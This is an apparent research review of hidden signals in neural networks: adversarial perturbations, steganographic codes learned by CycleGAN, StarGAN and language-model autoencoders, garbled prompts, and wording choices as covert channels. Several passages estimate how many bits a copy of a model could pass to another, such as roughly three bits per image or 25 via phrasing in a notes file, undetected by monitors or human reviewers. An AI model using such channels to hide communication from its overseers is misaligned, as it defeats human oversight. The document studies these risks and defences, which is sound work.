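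Robust and non-robust features are also harder to separate than the original experiments suggested. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the training on "robustified" images and found that these images still contained non-robust features. The resulting network correctly classified only 2.0 percent of attacked images at a budget of 8 out of 255, compared with 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network.

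### More features than dimensions

The superposition account attributes the weakness to how a network stores features. Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network in superposition stores more features than that, so some directions must overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) describe superposition as normal in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A standard ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096.

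Overlap causes interference. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. Suppose 200 features each overlap the "cat" direction by 0.02. An ordinary photograph activates only a few of them, so they barely change the reading for "cat". An attacker who raises all 200 by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.4 to that reading, even if none of the features has anything to do with cats. This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise.

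*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests the idea in a very small network that squeezes 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition by changing how rare each feature was in the data, since the network stores more features when they are rarer. More superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, where nobody can count the true features, they used an indirect measure and found signs that adversarial training reduced superposition there too. Attacked images also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones in the last group of layers. But the researchers could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not show that it makes real networks easier to attack.

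Stevinson and colleagues went further by predicting the attacks themselves, calculating the best attack in an artificial task from the overlaps alone. A standard search found attacks that closely matched this prediction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had enough room to keep all classes at right angles, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

They also explained that attacks transfer between networks because correlations in the data determine which features a network can overlap without losing much performance. When the data was strongly correlated, separately trained networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98 percent of attacks transferred. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and only 5 percent transferred.

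The theory fit real image classifiers less well when they had more numbers with which to represent the classes. When the researchers forced a classifier to represent ten classes with two numbers, overlaps between the classes predicted the side effects of an attack with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was only 0.16 when the classifier had ten numbers. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

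Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training reduces superposition in some cases and increases it in others. If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training ought to reduce it everywhere. They measured superposition by comparing an estimate of how many features a network effectively uses with its number of units. On hard tasks or in small networks, adversarial training cut the number of features, by up to 60 percent for ten-class problems. On easy tasks or in large networks, the number rose, sometimes doubling. In a ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half their features while deep layers gained up to four times as many. These networks became more robust even where superposition increased.

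Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. In all four settings he tried, adversarial training made the network discard exactly the 70 weak features, while ordinary training discarded none in two of the settings. Discarding non-robust features leaves fewer to store, which would explain why superposition falls. However, Elimadi made the weak features 30 times fainter than the strong ones, so it is not very surprising that an attack swamped them, and he had not yet tested the idea in a full-sized network.

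A survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that the formula for such attacks does not alone show that superposition causes them. Both accounts can also be true, since data can contain faint but useful patterns and a network can store them in overlapping directions that create further weaknesses. The accounts differ in that an attack on a useful feature adds evidence, however faint, for the wrong class, while an attack through interference can use pixel changes unrelated to that class.

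### Copies need only respond alike

Whether a pattern is truly predictive may hardly matter for two copies of one network, which could pass information through a quirk that predicts nothing about the world. This is an inference, because none of these experiments had one copy signal to another. Copies with identical weights compute the same function, so a pattern that changes one copy's answer from "dog" to "plane" also changes the other's when the rest of the input is the same. Nakkiran's altered images fooled their target network 98.6 percent of the time, so they would fool an exact copy equally often, even though they fooled new networks less than 1 percent of the time. Networks that aren't copies need something in common, either features that both learned from similar data or a similar arrangement of overlaps.

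Such a quirk could carry a fair amount of information. If an attacker can make the network assign an image to any of nine wrong classes with 98.6 percent success, the choice of class conveys about three bits per image. A monitoring network with different weights would probably not detect anything unusual. Another copy of the same network would respond, but its response alone would not indicate that anything was wrong.

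The quirk would work when a copy reads the image but not when a developer trains a fresh network on it, since new networks learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's images. Cropping or recolouring the image would often destroy it. Some published perturbations are smaller than one brightness level, so saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them. Copies of a language model also usually have different contexts and choose their words partly at random, which makes their responses less alike than those of two image classifiers.

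These results also don't suggest that a network could compose such a pattern itself in a single run. Nakkiran's search used the target network's weights, ten other networks, and repeated small adjustments to each image.

### What people see in a fraction of a second

The claim that people can't see these patterns long rested on informal impressions. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested it on 38 volunteers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed their image changes to fool ten networks at once, because changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool people too. Each network first blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The volunteers saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and then pressed a button to choose between dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

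The alterations changed pixel values by at most 32 out of 255, which was enough for people to notice on the screen but too little to change what the picture showed. Since any visible disturbance might cause errors, the researchers also tested pictures with the same alteration turned upside down. This control changed networks' answers on fewer than 1.5 percent of images, and it affected people less than the upright version did. Volunteers were less accurate with the upright alteration in 61 of 91 cases, counting each volunteer once for every pair of classes they sorted.

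In a further test, volunteers had to choose between two wrong answers, for example calling an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a dog or a cat. For all three pairs of answers, they chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time, whereas their choices would have split evenly if the alteration had only spoiled the picture. The bias was clear in their quicker responses but not statistically significant in their slowest.

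People with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that smaller alterations could work too. Their example was a cat that looked more like a dog at a budget of 8, but it had resembled a dog to begin with. Their experiment shows that human vision and networks share some of the features that attacks exploit, but not that people respond to changes too faint to notice.

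### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave about 1,800 online participants as much time as they wanted. In most of the eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had given each picture a surprising label and asked them to guess the label. The table shows the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance, and the share of images on which agreement was above chance.

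| Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label among 48 | 88% | 79% |
| Abstract patterns | "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Coloured static | Which of 8 images fits a label | 81% | 100% |
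| Altered handwritten digits | Which other digit | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| Objects with an altered texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

These percentages make people seem more accurate than they were, because anyone who does slightly but reliably better than guessing counts as "above chance". In the first experiment, average agreement was 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

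*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes even this much agreement, describing it as weak, very uneven across people and images, and the result of educated guesses. For example, someone who sees an orange-yellow blob and must choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" can pick the bagel by colour alone. In five further experiments, the researchers varied the images, the available answers, the method of attack and the network's training data. Once they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

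Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection by asking people to choose between the machine's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and people still did better than chance on 71 percent of images. But all their images contained visible patterns. They doubted that people could succeed with the faintest attacks, such as the tiny changes to every pixel that make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

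### Being influenced and being able to read

An alteration can slightly affect people's choices without giving them a signal they can read. To read a signal, a person must be able to tell reliably which message a picture carries from that picture alone. At 74 percent agreement on a two-way choice, a viewer receives at most about 0.17 bits per picture, while a network could receive about three bits from Nakkiran's attack. If an alteration raised agreement only to 52 percent, the viewer would receive about 0.001 bits per picture, and conveying a single bit would take nearly 900 independent judgements.

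The viewer would also need to know the possible messages. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could name the machine's label without some idea of the options. A reviewer who looks through a folder of saved images has no list of possible messages and may not suspect that the images contain any.

Groups and practice can help people recognize these patterns. For three-quarters of the static images, the most popular human answer matched the machine's, although individuals often disagreed. People also improved at this task over time, as the ophthalmologists in the retina study did after learning what to look for. A trained panel with a list of suspected meanings might therefore detect some signals that a single reviewer would miss, if the patterns are strong enough to see.

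Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may miss fainter patterns, such as the one in the panda picture, only because their eyes can't detect them. But according to Elsayed and colleagues, people still find no meaningful structure in the panda pattern when it is magnified.

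## Has a network learned to send itself a hidden message?

Researchers made most of the faint patterns described so far with a search procedure that adjusted each image many times. In CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style to another, one trained network wrote faint patterns into its output in a single run, and another network read them. The networks developed this code during training, without anyone designing it, because it lowered their measured error.

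### From photograph to map and back

Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced CycleGAN in 2017 for tasks without matching pairs of images. To turn aerial photographs into street maps, a developer needs a collection of each, but the two collections needn't show the same places. The system has two image-producing networks, called generators. F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real maps and photographs from generated ones. Training rewards the generators for images that the discriminators classify as real.

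Realism alone isn't enough, because F could turn every photograph into a convincing map of somewhere else. CycleGAN therefore also penalises the generators if an image changes on a round trip:

reconstruction loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The bars measure the total difference between two images, pixel by pixel. The first term compares a photograph with the version that G rebuilds from F's map, and the second does the same for a map. Developers usually give this loss ten times the weight of the realism score. The loss was meant to make F draw the roads and buildings in the right places, since G would need them to rebuild the photograph.

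But a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. A building may appear as the same grey shape whether its roof is black or white, so many photographs correspond to one map. Suppose half of all roofs are black (0) and half are white (1). If G used only the visible map, it could not tell which colour a roof was, and whatever shade g it output, its average error would be ½g + ½(1 − g) = 0.5. But if F makes the grey shape one brightness level lighter whenever the roof is white, and G learns to detect that difference, the error falls to zero. The shape's brightness changes by only 1/255, or about 0.004, which is unlikely to help the discriminator distinguish the map from a real one.

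Ordinary training can produce this solution. The training software calculates how each pixel of the map affects G's error, then adjusts F's weights to reduce that error. An attacker building an adversarial example makes the same kind of calculation but uses it to change a single image. Because training adjusts F's weights instead, F gradually learns to add the useful changes itself.

### Roof details from a blank patch

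Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They then gave F a new photograph in which a white roof had a pattern of black dots. F's map showed that area as solid grey, but G rebuilt the dots perfectly from the map. They saw details reappear like this with nearly every photograph, and also when they trained CycleGAN on other kinds of images.

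When they increased the local contrast of F's map, the areas that had looked blank turned out to contain a fine texture. A real map showed no such signal under the same treatment. To see how much G depended on the texture, they added random noise z to F's map and measured the effect on the rebuilt photograph:

V = the average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

Fine-grained noise too faint for people to notice, with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, was enough to bring V close to its maximum. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, hardly affected G's output. The visible roads and buildings are mostly smooth patterns too, so G was getting most of its information from the texture and surprisingly little from the map that a person would see.

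Chu and colleagues also looked at how the texture represents an object. They edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, made a second version with the tree somewhere else, and recorded how each edit changed F's map. They then added both changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, to the original map. G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws. For such small changes, the effects simply add up:

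G(F(x) + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ G(F(x)) + effect of Δ₁ + effect of Δ₂

One map can therefore carry many details without much interference. Each change extended far beyond the tree, although G still drew the tree when the researchers removed the distant part. But the code depended on the rest of the image. When the researchers added Δ₁ to an entirely different map, G didn't always draw a tree and sometimes produced flaws.

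In a final test, the researchers chose a photograph and searched for a map that would make G produce it. They could start from virtually any map and add a signal too faint to see. The necessary signal became weaker as CycleGAN's training continued, so G was becoming easier to control. Whereas adversarial training is meant to stop small changes from affecting a network's answer, G's training rewarded it for responding to them, because every signal it could read reduced its reconstruction error.

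### Is this a message, and is it to itself?

The rebuilt roof dots show that information passed through the map, and the noise tests show that G read it from the texture. To count as a message, the texture must also be there because of its effect on G. It meets this condition because its only benefit in training was to improve G's reconstruction, and the training software adjusted F's weights for that benefit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as a way for the generators to satisfy the reconstruction requirement without learning the intended translation.

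F and G have different weights, so one could object that CycleGAN consists of two networks communicating with each other. StarGAN, a system for editing faces, removes this objection because it has only one generator. The generator receives a face and an instruction, such as "add glasses", and training requires that the opposite instruction restore the original face:

G(G(x, Δ), −Δ) ≈ x

Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, used the StarGAN generator to add glasses to a picture of a face. The edited picture had glasses but had lost the person's wrinkles and moles. When they used the same generator to remove the glasses from the edited picture, almost all the lost details returned. The first call had therefore passed information to the second, which used the same weights, in a form that people couldn't see in the image.

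The hidden information also interfered with later edits. When Gao and colleagues gave the edited picture back to the generator with a different request, it tended to return the original face instead of making the requested change. To isolate the hidden signal, they asked the generator twice in a row to change nothing. The first output had visibly different hair and wrinkles from the original, while the second matched the original almost perfectly. The two outputs differed mainly in fine detail, as in CycleGAN's maps.

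### Two ways to measure the hidden signal

Researchers usually can't subtract the hidden signal from a generated map, because they don't know what the map would look like without it. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) devised two indirect measures in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*. They tested CycleGAN on aerial photographs and on scenes from the video game GTA V. For the game scenes, the "map" is a segmentation map, which gives each type of object, such as roads or cars, its own colour. In one example, CycleGAN wrongly coloured a car as building and tree, yet rebuilt the car perfectly from that map.

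Their first measure is reconstruction honesty. Real maps use a fixed palette, so the researchers replaced each pixel of the generated map with the nearest palette colour. This rounding, written q, removes faint variations but leaves the visible map nearly unchanged. They then compared the reconstruction errors:

honesty gap = the average of ‖G(q(F(x))) − x‖ − ‖G(F(x)) − x‖

If G uses only the visible colours, rounding makes little difference and the gap is near zero. A large gap means G relied on the faint variations.

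The second measure is noise sensitivity. The researchers added noise to the map, calculated the average squared change in the reconstruction, and combined the results for noise strengths from zero to about 25 brightness levels. If a network reads a faint texture, very little noise should disrupt its reconstruction. Lower numbers are better on both measures.

| System | Driving: honesty gap | Driving: noise sensitivity | Maps: honesty gap | Maps: noise sensitivity |
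|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| CycleGAN, trained with noise | 9.2 | 94 | 12.3 | 222 |
| CycleGAN, extra discriminator | 11.4 | 213 | 7.5 | 235 |
| UNIT | 6.4 | 362 | 19.6 | 528 |
| MUNIT, with reconstruction loss | 2.5 | 245 | 21.4 | 687 |

UNIT translates images through an internal representation that both kinds of image share, and MUNIT separates an image's content from its style. Both showed signs of hidden information, so the problem is not limited to CycleGAN's design. However, Bashkirova and colleagues had improved MUNIT's translations by adding an explicit reconstruction loss, which the original lacks.

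The measures sometimes conflict. On the driving scenes, UNIT had a much smaller honesty gap than CycleGAN but was still very sensitive to noise. UNIT also translated these scenes much less accurately, scoring 7.5 percent compared with CycleGAN's 22.6 percent. If a reconstruction is already poor, rounding may not make it much worse, so a small gap is weak evidence that a system hides no information.

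Bashkirova and colleagues also tried a one-to-one task, in which the system turned one computer-generated actor into another performing the same action against the same background. The system doesn't have to discard much here, so it should have little information to hide. CycleGAN still scored 6.5 for sensitivity to noise, and training with noise reduced the score to 1.1. They concluded that hiding occurs even in one-to-one tasks. But they report only noise sensitivity for this task, and a network can be sensitive to noise without reading a hidden message, so the evidence is weaker than for maps and driving scenes.

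*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) shows more clearly that a system may hide information it could have drawn openly. It describes a CycleGAN trained to turn simple drawings of cell nuclei into realistic microscope images and back. In one extreme case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the second generator rebuilt the original drawing of many nuclei almost perfectly from it. The first generator could have shown every nucleus, but the discriminator tested only whether the image looked real, and an image with missing nuclei still looks real.

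### Adding noise during training

To discourage this, Bashkirova and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of about 8 brightness levels to each generated map before the second generator received it. If F encodes details in a texture fainter than the noise, the noise disrupts them and the reconstruction gets worse, so training should stop favouring the texture.

On the driving scenes, the honesty gap fell from 27.4 to 9.2 and noise sensitivity fell by almost 80 percent. On the maps, the gap fell to 12.3, but noise sensitivity fell by only 12 percent. Different settings may explain part of this difference. For the driving scenes, the researchers also reduced the weight on the reconstruction loss from 10 in each direction to 5 and 3, which weakened the training pressure to hide information. They kept the weight at 10 for the maps, so the map result better isolates the effect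 of noise.

The other remedy was an extra discriminator, which received a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and had to identify which was generated. The ordinary discriminator never receives real and generated versions of the same scene, so it may have trouble detecting a hidden signal. With the extra discriminator, the honesty gap fell to 11.4 on the driving scenes and 7.5 on the maps. Some information about road markings stayed hidden in the driving scenes, and noise sensitivity hardly changed on the maps.

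It isn't obvious why the extra discriminator should help, because it never receives the map that contains the signal. The researchers had again reduced the reconstruction weights, this time to between 1 and 2, which could account for some of the improvement. They tried lower weights without the extra discriminator on the driving scenes and got unreliable translations, but they don't report the honesty gap for those runs.

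Reducing the hidden signal made the translations only slightly better. Adding noise raised accuracy on the driving scenes from 22.6 to 24.0 percent, while a system trained on matching pairs reached 40.4 percent. The hidden signal was therefore not the main reason for CycleGAN's mistakes.

### Denoisers and filters

Because the hidden signal looks like noise, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, placed a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, between the generators. They used the system to turn daytime driving scenes into night scenes, then trained a segmentation network on the results. That network performed better than ones trained on images from ordinary CycleGAN or from the image translators MUNIT or DRIT.

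Utz and colleagues compared a denoiser against two alternatives, adding noise and applying a simpler filter. The filter describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and removes the finest half. They filtered the image only when calculating the reconstruction loss, so the discriminator still evaluated the unfiltered image and the generator could still produce realistic fine detail.

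To compare the methods, the researchers trained a network only on generated images and the matching rebuilt drawings, then tested how well it found nuclei in real microscope images. A hidden signal makes the training data misleading, because a drawing may mark nuclei that the image doesn't show. The F1 score combines the share of the network's detections that are correct with the share of real nuclei it finds. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps the real nucleus closely enough.

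| Method | F1, standard overlap | F1, strict overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Filter that removes fine detail | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoiser | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Added noise | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The filter raised the score by 5.4 points under the standard test and by 24 points under the strict one. The denoiser did about as well under the standard test, but some rebuilt drawings still contained nuclei missing from the images, so the denoiser had not removed the whole signal. Added noise seemed to stop the hiding but made training unstable, and results varied widely across the three runs. On a second, less varied set of images, ordinary CycleGAN hid less and scored 92.1 percent, which the filter raised to 94.1 percent.

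Utz and colleagues saw no hidden signal after training with the filter, but they judged this by comparing images and drawings by eye. The filter left enough room for one. It takes about five numbers to describe an ellipse's position, size, shape and angle, so at one byte per number, 150 ellipses take only 750 bytes. Half the wave patterns in a 256-by-256 image could hold about 4,000 bytes at one bit each. The filter therefore seems to have made hiding a signal harder to learn rather than impossible.

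### Does the signal move elsewhere?

Training through a filter may also teach the generators to hide information in signals that survive it, if the filter leaves enough room. The clearest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who altered the edited faces during training before giving them back to the generator. They flipped the images, changed their colours, or rotated, moved and resized them. They wrote that the model "can still find a way to hide the information", and the edited faces still lacked fine detail.

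Flipping is easy to get around because the researchers also flipped the target image. A flipped texture can encode a flipped face, so the generator needs only a code that works in both directions. Random noise reduced the hiding somewhat, but the image quality was poor.

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, tried a much harsher treatment. Their first generator labelled street scenes by giving each pixel 20 scores, one for each class of object, and the second rebuilt the photograph from those scores. Training could use the correct labels to check that the right class scored highest at each pixel. But many different sets of scores would pass that check, so the generators could hide information in the exact values.

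They rounded every score to one of four values before passing the scores to the second generator. The overlap between predicted and correct regions rose from 39.4 to 45.1 percent, so they assumed the hidden signal was gone. But the second generator reconstructed the photographs almost as accurately as before, with a typical error of about 5.4 percent of the brightness range in both cases.

There is reason for doubt, because even after this rounding the scores had more than enough capacity to store the whole picture. Four possible values take two bits to store, so 20 scores hold 40 bits per pixel, while an ordinary colour photograph uses 24. When the researchers allowed only two values per score, the scores largely stopped describing the scene correctly, and their overlap with the correct regions fell to 7.7 percent. Yet the second generator could still rebuild the scene, with the reconstruction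 error rising only to about 6 percent. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt did not test directly for a hidden signal in these runs, so the generators may have moved it into the coarser values, or the second generator may have become better at filling in missing detail.

### Giving the information an open route

As a different kind of remedy, Chu and colleagues suggested giving each map an extra channel, alongside red, green and blue, for information that the map can't show. The generators could then store roof colours there and would have less need to hide them in the visible image. They left this for future work.

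Gao and colleagues did something similar in their own face editor. They passed the fine detail of the original face directly to the last part of the generator, so the edited picture could show wrinkles and moles. They also added a discriminator that judged only fine detail and rejected faces that looked too smooth. With both changes, the difference between two successive "no change" outputs was 0.021, compared with 0.049 without the direct route and 0.057 without the extra discriminator. The versions that flipped, recoloured or moved the images had differences between 0.059 and 0.078.

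They had also considered a more direct fix, penalising the generator whenever it altered an image it had been asked to leave unchanged. Other face editors had used this penalty, but it tended to make them leave faces unchanged even when someone requested an edit.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the hidden information an open route and adds noise to the image. In the paper's example, CycleGAN turned a map with printed place names into an aerial photograph with no visible names, then restored the names when it turned the photograph back into a map. In StegoGAN, a small network identifies features that have no counterpart in a photograph and sends them directly to the generator that rebuilds the map. Noise in the photograph makes it harder to hide the same information there. On French maps, the typical pixel error fell from 27.0 to 22.5, but this measures the quality of the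 maps, not how much hidden information remained.

Wu and colleagues also mention that developers can remove the loss term for the round trip from photograph to map and back. The first generator then gets no reward for preserving details that the map can't show. All these approaches reduce the incentive to hide information, while a filter only makes hiding it harder.

### A pair of language models

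A newer system trains two language models in much the same way, with text in place of the map. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the system, which is meant to translate a language model's activations into English. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. One model, the verbalizer, receives one such list, h, and writes a short explanation, z. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild h from z alone. Both begin as copies of the model under study, and training reduces the error ‖h − R(z)‖², where R is the reconstructor.

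This formula doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. The researchers expected that the two models might develop a private code, and in some early runs the explanations did turn into garbled text while reconstruction improved, so the models had learned to exchange information in a form that people couldn't read. Unlike with CycleGAN's hidden texture, anyone who saw the garbled text would know that something was wrong.

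To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary English summaries. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting behaviour. They saw no hidden code in the later runs, but thought one would probably emerge with enough training.

Readable text could still contain a private code. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Suppose the verbalizer consistently writes "king" where it would have written "river", and makes similar swaps for other words. If the reconstructor learns to reverse the swaps, the score stays the same, but a person reading the text gets a false account. The paper also cites an autoencoder that began training with implausible explanations. That autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard version,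 although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

Denamganaï then tested two publicly released pairs by giving their explanations to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. For the pair built on Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the original one. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests that the pair had developed some private conventions. The size of the hidden message, if there was one, is unknown. Explanations from both pairs were poor at distinguishing true accounts from similar false ones, and the private conventions didn't explain this weakness.

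### The conditions that made hiding pay

In all these systems, training directly rewarded a network for helping another network, or a later run of itself, to recover information. This reward matters more than a difference in complexity between the two kinds of image. That difference explains why CycleGAN had to hide roof colours to rebuild them later, but the generator in the microscope study hid some nuclei even though it could have drawn them all.

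The networks also trained together, so each could adapt to the other's code. In CycleGAN, the sender received a pixel-by-pixel calculation of which changes would help the receiver. Such detailed guidance isn't essential. In the language models, the verbalizer learned by reinforcement learning, which scored each explanation but didn't calculate how each word affected the reconstructor. Some early runs still produced garbled text that conveyed information.

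A decoder may not need to train with the encoder that hid the message. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) examined 11 models deliberately trained to hide one image inside another. A decoder trained with its own encoder could also reveal the content of images hidden by other models. Most of these models hid images in fine or moderately fine detail, so different hiding methods can have enough in common for another model's decoder to read them. Nobody has shown the same for the accidental codes in CycleGAN or StarGAN.

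Finally, the checks on the carrier allowed a hidden signal. CycleGAN's discriminator checked whether a map looked real, but didn't compare it with the correct map for that photograph. Bashkirova and colleagues say that hiding doesn't occur in systems whose discriminators have the correct labels. But the 20 scores in the street-scene study suggest that correct labels prevent hiding only if they fix every detail the receiver can use.

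Saving a finished model's output for a later call doesn't recreate these conditions, because the weights no longer change and the first call gets no reward for helping the second. A developer would come closer by training a model on tasks that span several calls, with notes passed between them. If the reward for finishing the task also reinforced the earlier notes, training would favour any notes that helped the later calls, whether or not people could understand why they helped.

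## Does text carry patterns that models use and people miss?

Language models mostly pass text from one call to the next, and text can't hold a signal as faint as CycleGAN's. No word lies a fraction of the way from "start" to "begin", so every change to a text puts a different word or mark in front of the reader. (Invisible characters are an exception, but a simple program can find them.)

People can still miss a pattern in text if it lies in a choice that doesn't change the meaning, or if the text looks like nonsense to them but has a definite effect on a model. A reviewer would notice the nonsense without understanding it, but would see no sign of a pattern hidden in ordinary prose.

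### How much room is there in the wording?

Suppose a notes file has 25 sentences, and a model could phrase each in two equally good ways, such as "The build failed because the key had expired" and "The build failed because of an expired key". The file then has 2²⁵ possible versions, about 33.5 million, all with the same meaning. If the first phrasing stands for 0 and the second for 1, the choice of version can carry 25 bits, enough to spell any five letters. Four good phrasings per sentence would give 50 bits, far fewer than the roughly 150,000 that the small image described earlier could hold.

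Free choice is only an upper limit on the information passed. Let S be a secret that the sender holds, W the wording it chooses and R the receiver's response. If the text is the receiver's only source of information about the secret, then

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; W) ≤ H(W) ≤ 25 bits

H(W) measures how unpredictable the wording is. I(S; W) is the number of bits that the wording reveals about the secret, and I(S; R) is the number that affect what the receiver does. Each can be far below the limit:

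- **Habit.** If the model uses its favourite phrasing 90 percent of the time, each sentence offers only 0.47 bits, and the whole file offers less than 12. The model could use more of the room by breaking its habits, but a statistical check might then detect the change.
- **Chance.** Random variation in a model's wording reveals nothing about the secret, however large it is.
- **Misreading.** At the 40 percent error rate in the earlier example, 25 sentences convey at most about 0.7 bits.

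### Prompts that look like nonsense

Models can act on strings that people find unreadable. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, had the open model Vicuna write 100 replies to a clear prompt. A search program then looked for a different prompt that would make those replies as likely as possible, swapping one token at a time. To compare the two prompts, the researchers calculated

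difference = the average of log P(reply | clear prompt) − log P(reply | new prompt)

A difference of zero means that two prompts have the same effect. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a difference of 3.7. Given the same replies, GPT-4 guessed that the prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which is readable but had a difference of 19.4. Across 100 prompts, the search ended closer in effect to the original than GPT-4's guess about 92 percent of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54 percent of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

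The garbled prompts also worked on models that weren't used to find them. GPT-4 gave its top rating to Gemini Pro's answers for 75 of the 100 prompts, to its own answers for 62 and to Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. A receiver therefore doesn't need the same weights as the model used to find the prompt.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract facts from such strings. They shuffled the words of a clear passage, added exclamation marks, and searched for token swaps that made two open models more likely to translate the result back into the original. They then asked other models plain questions about the garbled passage. Some passages contained invented facts about companies and people, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Others were simple maths problems. The table shows average accuracy for five models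 not used in the search.

| Passage | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Clear text | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled text from the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |

People can partly read these strings. The garbled version of a problem about starfish, for example, still contains "seastar", "arms" and "14". When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words, the strings worked much worse. But the shuffled text also contained the original words, so the search must have added something useful. It may have put some words back into a helpful order or introduced odd tokens that affect models.

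The evidence about those odd tokens is mixed. Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time and found that those from the original text usually affected the model most, which suggests that the model was filtering out the rest as noise. Melamed and colleagues found that random replacements damaged garbled prompts more than clear ones, so the odd tokens seem to matter too. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier evidence that machine-made prompts and comparable natural text often follow different pathways through a model's layers. Duan and colleagues did not test human readers, so we don't know how large the gap is between models and people.

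Fine-tuning can also make models better at reading garbled text. Models that Duan and colleagues fine-tuned on garbled maths problems solved 31.8 percent of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6 percent for models fine-tuned on clear problems.

In both studies, the sender was a search program that used the weights of open models to test many candidate strings, and a model writing a note does not have such a program to help it. The pairs of language models described in the previous section sometimes exchanged information in garbled text, but only after training together on a task that rewarded it.

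### A signature in ordinary prose

Readable text also contains patterns that can reveal which model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each. The classifier identified the correct model for 97.1 percent of new replies, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

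Much of the signal was in how often each model used particular words. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". After the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words, a newly trained classifier still scored 88.9 percent. Shuffling the letters reduced the score to 39.1 percent. A classifier given only the first token of a reply scored about 50 percent. The models also differed in what they included, since a classifier scored 58.1 percent even on one-paragraph summaries of the replies written by another model.

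People can see all these words, but few could track small differences in how often thousands of them appear. A trained receiver can, and it uses those differences to identify which model wrote the text. Identifying one of five models conveys at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Another reply from the same model mostly repeats that information, because the differences are habitual and don't depend on the information the model has.

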